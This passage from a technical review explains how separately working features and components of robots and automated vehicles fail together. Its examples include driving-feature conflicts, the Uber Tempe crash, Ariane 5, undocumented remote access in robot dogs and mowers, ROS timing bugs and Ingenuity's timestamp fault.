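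Within each band, the score also falls as the test gets closer to the next band. The researchers convert a distance *x* into *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), which is always less than 1. If the rules weaken an emergency braking command and the car comes within 4 metres of the car ahead, the test scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Coming within 1 metre scores 0.5, and a collision scores 0. The search starts with a varied set of random tests, combines pairs of good ones and makes small random changes to the combined tests. For each target it has not yet reached, it keeps the test with the lowest score.

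A test counted as a feature interaction failure only if the car broke a requirement with all four features running and did not break it with the responsible feature running alone. This excludes cases where, say, pedestrian protection was simply too weak. The researchers compared their score with two simpler guides, one that left out the unsafe replacement of commands and another that aimed only to execute every branch of the rules. They ran each search 20 times on each system, for 12 hours at a time, and found these average numbers of failures:

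| Guide for the search | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, unsafe replacements and broken requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and broken requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Each of these runs executed every branch of the integration rules, so a team that judged its tests by code coverage would have reported 100%. On the first system, that team would usually have found nothing wrong. This is perhaps the study's most useful result, because teams often use code coverage to judge whether testing is complete.

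The researchers then showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random, with one video of the whole system failing and another of the responsible feature working on its own. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused all four failures, said they had not known about them, and thought of ways to change the rules. The paper extends this judgement to the detected interactions in general, but four cases are too few to support that. The counts also don't measure how often a car would fail on the road, since the search deliberately seeks out failures and the systems were still early designs. But the engineers had already tried to resolve the interactions in a system with only four features, and the search still found several more overnight.

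### Repairing the rules

Two years later, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, tried to correct integration rules automatically. They again used two industrial systems with the same four features, and each system had 204 rules. A rule could have a wrong condition, like the 1-second threshold above, or be in the wrong place in the list. One failure involved both mistakes. A car following a faster one did not slow down when it passed a sign limiting its speed to 50, because the cruise control rule came before the traffic sign rule.

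The researchers' program, ARIEL, checks which rules were in force when each failure occurred and gives more weight to severe failures. It then changes a threshold or comparison, or moves a rule, and reruns the tests. It keeps partial repairs as starting points for further changes. For the speeding car, ARIEL moved the traffic sign rule above the cruise control rule and made it take effect at a greater distance, which gave the car time to slow down.

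ARIEL got both systems to pass all their tests in each of 20 runs, after an average of 5 hours for one and 11 hours for the other. The best of the simpler methods, which made several random changes at once, succeeded within 16 hours in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second.

These are good results, but one system had only nine tests and the other seven. The researchers used the same tests to guide the repairs and to judge them, so a repaired rule could still cause a crash in a situation that none of the tests covered. Running the 2018 search on the repaired systems would be a stronger check.

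When asked how they would fix each failure, the engineers nearly always suggested adding a rule for that particular situation. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that it was better to change existing rules where possible, because a long list is hard to maintain and a new rule can introduce new faults. But ARIEL never adds a rule, so it cannot help when one is missing.

### Why exceptions accumulate

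The simplest way to settle conflicts is a fixed priority. Pedestrian protection might come first, followed by emergency braking, traffic signs and cruise control. Such a list is easy to read and to check the software against, but no order is right in every situation. In an example from the 2018 study, a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead accelerates through the junction. Traffic sign recognition, which would brake for the light, should take priority if the car can stop safely. Otherwise, cruise control should take priority and follow the car ahead. Whether the car can stop safely depends on its speed and position, the weather, the road and the distance to the car behind.

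The engineers therefore have to write an exception. If a supplier later adds a feature that speeds the car up to avoid being hit from behind, someone must decide where it ranks against the other four features, and decide again for the traffic light. As features are added, the team eventually spends most of its time on these exceptions. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017) argue in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* that each new feature comes with its own set of exceptions, and that the number of exceptions may grow exponentially with the number of features.

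The researchers instead write a rule for each quantity that the features try to control, such as speed, without mentioning the features. If cruise control requests 30 metres per second, a speed limiter 25 and a distance-keeping feature 22, a rule that takes the lowest value gives 22. Engineers can add another feature that requests speeds without changing the rule. The researchers tested this approach in a simulation with 15 automotive features and reported that it settled conflicts smoothly.

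Choosing the lowest requested speed works well as long as slower is safer, but it would defeat a feature that accelerates to get out of the way of a lorry. If one feature steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, averaging their requests would steer the vehicle straight at the obstacle. Zibaeenejad and colleagues also had to make exceptions. A safe speed in a bend depends on the steering angle, so the steering rule has to pass its result to the speed rule. Anti-lock braking and traction control have different purposes but both use the brakes, so the braking software has to take both into account.

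Engineers can also redesign the system so that the conflict cannot arise. In the warehouse robot from the first section, a single component could measure both the height of the load and the distance to the nearest person, and set a speed from which the robot can always stop. This is the most reliable solution but often the most expensive, especially if the redesign comes late enough to require new hardware. It also restricts later features, which must drive the wheels through that component. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes a more flexible approach, which is to relax the features' requirements while the system is running, though somebody must then decide how far each requirement can safely be relaxed.

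The most relevant recent results come from related problems. In telecommunications, where the study of feature interactions began, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) still lists as an open question what to do when two equally critical automatic controllers conflict. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that, in tests, eight car autopilots failed most often when switching from cautious driving to making progress. This resembles a feature interaction because two reasonable behaviours fail when the autopilot switches from one to the other.

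A single neural network that converts camera images directly into driving commands has no integration rules that could be wrong. In the same tests, however, autopilots of this type failed much more often than modular ones in situations that were not especially critical. When such a network fails, engineers also have no integration rules to check for the mistake. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers the repair of both neural networks and feature interactions.

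### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Another way to settle a conflict between features is to switch one of them off. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this arrangement. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other. The car's brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems commanded it to brake. Juarez Dominguez's definition covers the brake conflict, but a list of shared actuators would not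 include the radar interference, which travels through the air.

Uber's software therefore had to deal with the pedestrian by itself. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), but it kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
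| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Classification and path prediction failed together because the prediction was useful only if the classification stayed the same for a while, and nothing ensured that it would. The software was also not designed to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Such crossings were foreseeable, since Uber trained its human operators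 to watch for them.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard. This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

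Removing the one-second wait alone would not have helped much, because Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared per second. By a rough calculation, braking under that limit for the full 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 35. The software lost far more time in the four seconds before that, when it failed to recognise that the pedestrian was crossing.

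Volvo's emergency braking would probably have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures look generous, since Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB also reports that the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 30 mph, so a car travelling at about 43 mph would still be going about 13 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track and found that a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

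The conflict between the two systems explains why this protection was missing, but not why Uber's software misjudged the pedestrian's path or why the operator did not step in. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

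Uber shared responsibility for that failure of supervision. The NTSB said the company's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. Complacency tends to set in when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

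Switching off Volvo's braking was dangerous mainly because Uber replaced it with so little. Uber later resolved the conflict between Volvo's system and its own. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both commanded emergency braking. Volvo's system now stayed on while Uber's software was driving, and Uber's software kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed.

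## Functions that are left in, reused or undocumented

Uber's engineers knew about Volvo's emergency braking and chose to switch it off. A robot can also contain unintended features, which are software functions that nobody specified for this product or that someone left in by oversight. Some never run, but others start in conditions that nobody tested.

NASA's software engineering handbook sorts behaviour by whether it works and whether it is in the requirements. Behaviour that isn't in the requirements is a "good surprise" if it works and a "bad surprise" if it doesn't. This scheme handles some leftover functions badly, because a hidden login that works would count as a good surprise even if a stranger used it to drive the robot.

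### How unneeded functions get into a robot

Suppliers write components for many customers, so a bought-in component often has more features than any one robot needs. NASA's 2009 study of spacecraft software found that teams sometimes cannot easily separate the unneeded features from the rest. NASA concluded that teams have to test the unneeded features too, because they might interact with the needed ones. If a robot uses 6 of a motor controller's 20 features, those 6 form 15 pairs with each other and 84 pairs with unneeded features. An unneeded feature can start because of a default setting or a condition that the feature itself monitors. For example, the controller might enter a power-saving mode after ten minutes without a command. Testers who check only driving, turning and braking may never leave the robot idle for that long.

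Unneeded functions also come with code reused from an earlier machine. NASA calls the usual practice "clone-and-own", in which a team copies the software of a similar mission and adapts it. This often saves less than managers hope, because the old code was not designed to be adapted and the team ends up examining almost every line. Managers still favour such code because it is "flight-proven". NASA accepts that this is sometimes a good reason, but warns that old software may not suit a more ambitious mission and may have caused some of the trouble on the last one. A successful flight is evidence only of how the software performs in the conditions of that flight. An old function can keep running just because the old start-up sequence still calls it, and tests written from the new machine's requirements will not cover it.

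Engineers also build in ways to access the robot so they can load software, read logs or move a joint during assembly. If they leave this access in place for customer support, it may turn on whenever the robot starts, or only when someone who knows about it sends a command. Testing whether a robot mows a lawn properly will not reveal a hidden login, because the login does not affect mowing until somebody uses it.

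Settings can unlock functions too. Suppose the warehouse robot's software includes a calibration mode that technicians use with the wheels off the ground:

```
1  if mode == "normal":     limit = 2.0
2  if mode == "calibrate":  limit = 6.0
3  set_wheels(min(requested_speed, limit))
```

If someone leaves the robot in calibration mode and puts it back on the floor, it can travel at 6 metres per second. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 9 metres to stop instead of 1. Tests in normal mode never run the second assignment. In a real case from 2026, a flaw in Universal Robots' factory arms let anyone who could reach a certain network service run commands on the controller, but only if that service was switched on, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*. The company has released a fix, and there were no known attacks.

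Engineers can search for leftover functions by running the tests based on the requirements and recording which code never runs. The FAA uses this technique, structural coverage analysis, partly to help show that aircraft software has no unintended functions. NASA lists four explanations for code that the tests miss: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code that the software doesn't need, or deactivated code. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, advises removing dead code. Deactivated code is meant to run only in certain configurations, and the team should show that such a configuration exists. Structural coverage analysis finds only code that doesn't run during the tests.

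### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The rocket was steering itself. Its inertial reference system measured the rocket's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the main computer turned the engine nozzles in response.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a function that aligns the inertial system before launch. The function finds the direction of gravity and of north by assuming that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless once the rocket moves. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that controllers could restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took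 45 minutes or more. They used this option once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the option. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software, presumably because nobody wanted to change code that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software therefore still allowed the alignment function to keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

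The software calculated a number that depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large for the integer format the software was converting it to. The navigation computer reported the error and shut down, as specified. Its backup, which ran identical software, had done the same about a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

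The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct for the velocity value on Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements.

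The shutdown rule also made sense for random hardware failures. If each unit independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a flight, both would fail in only one flight in a million. But a design fault that both units share can stop both at once.

The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project's simulations of the whole flight used software stand-ins for the inertial units. The Board accepted the technical reasons for using stand-ins as valid, but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the real units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

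The Board named the conversion error and the missing protection as the primary technical causes. A function that the rocket did need could have failed in the same way, so the presence of an unneeded function does not fully explain the loss. But switching off the alignment at lift-off would have saved the rocket without anyone having to foresee the overflow. The Board recommended doing so, and added that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". It also wanted engineers to reverse the Ariane programme's assumption and treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

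Measuring code coverage would probably not have exposed the problem, because ordinary ground tests would have run the alignment function's code. Ariane 5 needed the function before launch, and it became useless only at liftoff.

### Remote access in a robot dog

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, contained an undocumented remote-access service. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by a hackers' association in Austin, calls it a backdoor that gave anyone with the right key complete control of the robot. The service came from another company and normally started when the robot did. Owners had no chance to opt in or out.

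SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that Makris and Finisterre found 1,919 robots that had connected to the service, only two of which were still active. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable. Axios called the flaw critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, rates it 6.6 out of 10, a medium score. The lower rating seems fairer, since an attacker needed a key and few robots were online, although anyone who did get in could have moved a robot standing next to people.

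Unitree acknowledged a vulnerability but denied that it was a backdoor. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said the service let customers control their robots remotely and that hackers had illegally obtained the key. It also said that the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it, and that owners could see the service among the robot's files. Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down five days later. According to AHA!'s timeline, someone had first raised the suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023.

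Makris told Axios that the cause could have been deliberate surveillance or just "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The researchers also found remains of an older, inactive remote-access program on the robot, which looks more like careless development than concealment but doesn't settle the matter. The standard definition of hidden functionality, as given by the vulnerability database GCVE, doesn't include intent. It covers functionality that is undocumented, outside the specification and not accessible in a way that is obvious to users. Unitree's point about visible files is weak by this definition, because few owners would search a robot dog's file system.

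### Lawnmowers that restored what owners deleted

A similar case in 2026 involved a more dangerous machine, Yarbo's garden robot, which weighs more than 100 kilograms and can mow lawns or clear snow. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes undocumented remote access, again found by Makris, that owners could not switch off in the settings and survived a factory reset. According to Sims, in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*, Makris could see information from around 11,000 devices and could restart a robot even while its owner was using the emergency stop. Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* puts the number of affected robots at about 6,000. It also describes a demonstration in which Makris, in Germany, drove a mower in the United States into a journalist lying on the grass. The contact was light, the blades were not turning and nobody was hurt.

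Yarbo's support staff at first described the access as a harmless diagnostic tool. In May, Yarbo (2026) confirmed the main technical findings and attributed them largely to old design choices in its support and maintenance systems. The company said the access was hard to delete because a separate function, meant to protect the robot from accidental damage, restored important files if they were lost and could also restore remote-access components. This was a feature interaction between a reliability function and a maintenance function. Yarbo later reported that it had revoked the old shared credentials and removed unneeded scripts from its software.

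Robot makers can no longer count on leftover or undocumented functions staying hidden. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues argue that generative AI now lets people without specialist knowledge find flaws in consumer robots. Repairs are slower to appear. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws had a confirmed fix by mid-November. The group that runs the database judged that 81 of the flaws could seriously affect physical safety. These figures cover security flaws in general, so they don't show how many came from leftover functions.

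### Removing, wrapping, separating and listing

Removing an unneeded function is the most thorough remedy, but the team must first make sure that nothing else depends on it, and then test the changed software. This extra work helps explain why the Ariane project left its alignment software alone. Customers often cannot remove part of a component they have bought, so NASA advises teams to check before buying whether they can separate the features they want, and to compare the cost of testing the rest with the cost of writing only what they need. The maker also has to remove the function from its master copy. When Yarbo owners deleted the remote access themselves, the next update restored it.

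When a team has to keep a component whole, it can wrap it in a layer of software that passes on only approved requests. A wrapper around the warehouse robot's wheel software would accept a requested speed but refuse a request to change the mode. Rushby also suggests partial evaluation, in which a tool fixes some inputs in advance and simplifies the program accordingly. With the mode fixed as "normal", the three lines above become one:

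```
set_wheels(min(requested_speed, 2.0))
```

Deleting the code for a calibration mode removes the mode, whereas a wrapper that blocks requests leaves it in the software, where a memory fault could activate it. A wrapper also cannot stop a function that runs without a request. Ariane's alignment function was already running at lift-off, and the Go1's remote access started when the robot was switched on.

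Partitioning limits the damage a function can do once it is running. The processor's hardware can block one program from writing to another's memory, and a scheduler can give each program a fixed share of time. If a logging program has 2 milliseconds in every 10 and gets stuck in a loop, the braking program still gets its own share. Rushby points out that partitioning leaves physical pathways open. Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks were separate systems, but debris from a burst tyre could rupture a tank. Partitioning also doesn't stop a program from sending bad data through a permitted channel, so run-time monitors are needed to catch it. Ariane's inertial units already had their own computers, but their misleading data reached the main computer over the connection the designers had provided.

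A software bill of materials lists every component in a product, with its supplier and version. The Go1's buyers could have learned from such a list that the robot contained another company's remote-access service, provided that Unitree had listed it. But a list of components gives little information about what each one does or when it runs. The Ariane engineers would have learned little from one, because they already knew whose inertial system they were using and had chosen its software because it was familiar.

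## Timing, messages and outdated data between components

Ariane 5's main computer steered the rocket using a message it had misread. Most robots also depend on a constant stream of messages between separate programs for sensing, planning and moving. A message that arrives late, out of order or not at all can make the robot move wrongly even if each program works on its own.

### How the programs exchange data

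Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) to pass these messages. Despite its name, ROS is a free collection of tools and ready-made software that usually runs on top of Linux. It began at Stanford University and now offers more than 4,000 packages, according to *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024).

Each program in ROS is called a node. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for nodes to communicate. A topic is a named channel for data that keeps changing, such as laser scans. Any node can publish messages to a topic, and every node that subscribes to it receives them. A service lets one node request something from another, such as the battery level, and get a reply. An action is for longer tasks, such as driving to another room. One node sends the goal, and another accepts or rejects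 it, reports progress and sends a result. The first node can cancel the goal before the task is finished.

A node handles an incoming message by running a function called a callback. A scheduler called the executor decides when each callback runs and whether two can run at the same time, so a node may act on a message some time after it arrives.

This arrangement lets engineers replace one scanner with another without rewriting the rest of the robot, but it also means that ROS can check very little in advance. Topic names are just text, so if the scanner publishes to "/scan" and the controller subscribes to "/laser_scan", both programs start normally but the controller never receives the scans. Timperley and colleagues found that such mistakes mostly show up only when the robot runs. If a programmer misspells the name of a setting, ROS may use a default value without warning.

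### From a bad message to a bad movement

Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner publishes the distance to the nearest person ten times a second, and the controller brakes when the latest value is below 1.5 metres. At 2 metres per second the robot needs 1 metre to stop, which leaves half a metre to spare. It covers that half metre in a quarter of a second, so it must start braking within a quarter of a second of the person coming within 1.5 metres.

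If the message is 0.4 seconds late, the robot travels 0.8 metres before it starts to brake. It then has only 0.7 metres left to stop, and hits the person at 1.1 metres per second.

Lost messages have a similar effect. In the worst case, the person comes within range just after a scan, so the next scan measures 1.3 metres and the one after that 1.1 metres. If only the first of these messages is lost, the robot still stops in time. If both are lost, it starts braking at 0.9 metres and hits the person at about 0.6 metres per second. If the scanner's program crashes, the controller may keep using the last distance it received, perhaps 4 metres, and never brake.

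Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. The robot may be braking for someone 1.4 metres away when an older message, delayed on the network, gives the distance as 3 metres. A controller that always uses the message it received last would release the brakes.

The usual defence against outdated data is to put a timestamp on every message. The controller can then ignore any message older than the last one it used, and stop the robot if it has had no new data for, say, 0.2 seconds. A much shorter limit would stop the robot whenever the network was briefly busy.

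Checks for outdated data can also go wrong. Timperley and colleagues describe a program that published the positions of a robot's joints without a timestamp, so the receiving programs ignored the data as outdated. In Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, a check for outdated perception data cleared the signals from an external source and kept the outdated ones, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025).

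Delays can also start inside a single processor. Suppose the warehouse robot's braking task has high priority, a map upload has medium priority and a logging task has low priority. Braking and logging share some memory, and a lock lets only one of them use it at a time. If logging holds the lock when the map upload starts, the upload interrupts logging, which has lower priority. If braking then needs the lock, it has to wait for logging, which is waiting for the upload. An upload lasting 0.3 seconds would delay the brakes as much as the two lost scans did. Engineers call this priority inversion, because a medium-priority task holds up a high-priority one. They can prevent it by giving logging the same priority as braking while it holds a lock that braking needs.

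### One lost image on Mars

A wrong timestamp can do more damage than a lost message. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made its sixth flight on Mars on 22 May 2021, at a height of 10 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explained what went wrong during the flight in *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*.

Ingenuity tracked its motion with an inertial unit, which measured acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements add up, so the navigation software corrected its estimates using photos of the ground taken 30 times a second. The software used each image's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples from earlier images should appear. It treated any difference between the prediction and where they actually appeared as an error in its estimates of position, speed and tilt.

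IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* reports that a glitch caused the loss of a single image about 54 seconds into the helicopter's flight. The missing image mattered little, since the next one came a thirtieth of a second later, but every later image had the wrong timestamp. The navigation software did not detect this and kept correcting errors that did not exist, so the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

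NASA's account doesn't give the size of the timing error, but even an error of one frame, a thirtieth of a second, would matter. At 4 metres per second, the helicopter moved 13 centimetres in that time. If it was also tilting at 30 degrees per second, its angle changed by 1 degree, which would shift the camera's view of the ground by another 17 centimetres from a height of 10 metres. The faster the helicopter moved or tilted in response to a false correction, the more the next image would differ from the prediction. This probably explains why the swinging persisted.

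Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. Its engineers had designed the flight control to stay stable despite large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the navigation software to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, to keep its estimates smooth near the ground. The swinging stopped once the software began ignoring the camera. The engineers did not have to foresee this fault to make either decision, which is a strong argument for building in such margins.

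### What goes wrong between robot programs

An interaction bug is a fault in how components, hardware and surroundings work together, as opposed to a fault inside one component. Chen and colleagues looked for such bugs in ten open-source ROS projects, which included software for navigation, robot arms and drones. The projects had 1,402 closed bug reports. The researchers searched these by keyword, read the likely ones and identified 364 interaction bugs. They then analysed a random sample of 121:

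| Where the interaction failed | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between programs | 83 | A second request to start a camera crashed its software |
| Between software and hardware | 18 | Several controllers were assigned the same joint |
| Between the robot and its surroundings | 20 | A robot did not update its route every second as intended, and hesitated for a long time in front of a new obstacle |

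Wrongly connected components accounted for 23 of the 121 bugs (19%). In some cases, topic names did not match or lacked the prefix that distinguishes one robot's topics from another's. In others, a node or publisher was missing or misconfigured.

Another 12 bugs were failures to coordinate the timing of events. In one, a navigation program deleted its old map when a new one arrived. A laser scan arrived at the same moment and triggered a callback that tried to read the deleted map, which crashed the program. In 11 more cases, programmers misused the executor. One drone program waited in a callback for a reply that only a second callback could handle, but its settings did not allow the two to run at the same time, so it waited forever.

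A 2019 report describes a failure in Navigation2, a software package that plans routes and steers robots along them. When a user pressed "cancel" during a journey, the request crashed the control program, and the robot kept moving even after it had hit an obstacle.

Another report on the same package suggests how this can happen. An unhandled software error left a robot moving at its last commanded velocity. A crashed controller can't send a stop command, and some motors carry out the last command until they receive a new one. In a wheeled robot, though not in a helicopter, a timer in the motor electronics could prevent this by cutting the speed to zero after, say, a fifth of a second without a command.

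Developers' fixes for 73 of the 121 bugs (60%) each followed one of 22 recurring patterns. Chen and colleagues hope that these patterns will help others repair similar bugs and perhaps automate the repairs. The figure makes the problem look easier than it is, because some of the patterns just undo the mistake. Correcting mismatched names, for example, is easy once an engineer has found the mismatch, which is the difficult part. Six of the 22 patterns also occurred only twice in the sample.

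The category is also very broad. In one of the 20 bugs involving a robot's surroundings, a controller calculated the robot's rotation in the wrong direction. This was an ordinary mistake in one component, and testing that component could have caught it. Mismatched names are closer to Rushby's unanticipated interactions, since only the combination fails.

### How common and how harmful are these bugs?

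The 364 interaction bugs make up about a quarter of the reports in the ten projects. Other studies give much lower figures. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined Autoware and Apollo, the self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The table compares its results with those of two later studies. "Concurrency" means mistakes in coordinating tasks that run at the same time.

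| Study | Sample | Faults related to timing or interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware | 6 concurrency bugs and 5 misuses of internal interfaces |
| Timperley and colleagues | 221 bugs in seven ROS systems | 20 concurrency faults and 28 faults in run-time configuration |
| Chen, Huai and colleagues | 1,331 repairs to Apollo and Autoware | 13.6% of repair labels for data flow, 6.5% for integrating modules and 0.3% for concurrency |

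Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers sorted the bugs. Garcia and colleagues define a concurrency bug as a misuse of programming tools such as locks and threads. They might well have classified a planner acting on an outdated obstacle position as an "incorrect algorithm" bug, their largest category, with 139 bugs. The data-flow repairs in the 2025 study include mistakes in passing data between functions of the same program, so not all of them are interaction bugs.

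The 2025 study also left out every repair that changed more than one file, which probably excluded some interaction bugs. The number excluded may be modest, since Timperley and colleagues found that 64% of repairs changed only one file, even though failures typically spread across several components.

All four studies rely almost entirely on bugs that developers fixed. This matters most for timing faults, which are often hard to reproduce and therefore hard to fix. Garcia and colleagues infer from the small number of concurrency reports that such errors are probably rare in self-driving software. The inference is weak, because a fault that crashes a program once a month, and never while a developer is watching, would also produce few reports.

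Based on these studies, interaction bugs could make up anywhere from a few per cent to a quarter of robot bugs, depending on the definition and the software, so we can't give a reliable share. The studies don't support the idea that most robot bugs are of this kind. In Apollo and Autoware, faulty algorithms caused more than a quarter of the bugs, and so did faulty configuration, which mostly stopped the software from building.

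The studies contain even less evidence about injuries. Garcia and colleagues found that 28% of the bugs directly affected driving, for example by making the car choose a wrong speed or leave its lane. Only five reports explicitly described a safety or security problem. The researchers suspect that many of the driving bugs were also dangerous, but the reports don't confirm this. The 53 reports of crashed software rarely mentioned whether the car stopped, kept accelerating or was even on a road. Chen and colleagues could determine the effect on the robot for only 86 of their 121 bugs. The most common effect was a software crash, with 27 cases. Seven bugs prevented the robot from ending an action properly.

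Bug reports also don't record how many hours the robots ran without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. Developers may have found many of the bugs in simulation, before the software moved a real machine. Companies that keep their code private usually keep their bug reports private too. Open-source reports are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen and of how developers repaired it.

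In the sample of Timperley and colleagues, 156 of the repaired bugs caused failures when the software started or ran. Developers included a test with only 15 of those repairs, so a later change could bring most of these bugs back without anyone noticing.

### Why these faults are hard to trace

Timing faults can easily escape testing. The program that crashed when a scan arrived while it was replacing its map had such a fault. If the dangerous moment lasted one millisecond and scans arrived every 100 milliseconds, each new map would have a 1% chance of causing a crash. A tester who loaded 20 maps would have an 82% chance of seeing no crash, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each loaded one map a day would have about ten crashes a day. Adding logging code can change the timing enough to hide the fault. A recording of the messages may not help much unless it also shows the order in which each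 program ran its callbacks.

Existing tools catch only some of these problems. Chen and colleagues point to one that can find topics with a subscriber and no publisher, or the reverse, before the robot runs. It misses connections that exist but are wrong. Other tools send the programs unusual messages, but they mainly look for crashes and similar general faults, so a robot that keeps running but rejects every task would pass.

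Investigations of faults that appear in use often start with very little information. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studied driverless Volvo haulage trucks that work in mines and quarries. A typical fault report states only that the truck stopped unexpectedly or failed to change state. People often write the report after the truck has stopped, so the time they give can be several minutes after the fault began. Automated analysis needs a time accurate to within a few seconds, because a few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data.

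The program that shows a problem may not have caused it. A fault that appears in the driving software can originate in a sensor, a delay, a wrong setting or an outside service. Some causes barely show up in a recording. The researchers' tools detect departures from normal behaviour, so they can miss a message that never arrived.

In one incident, a truck under a reduced speed limit was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp, which represented a drop it had to avoid. In some runs it drove onto the edge instead. The software searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded the limit, the search switched off and the software lost track of the edge. The person who reported the problem had noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. The developers fixed the problem by adding a margin to the speed threshold, so that small changes in speed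 no longer turned the search on and off.

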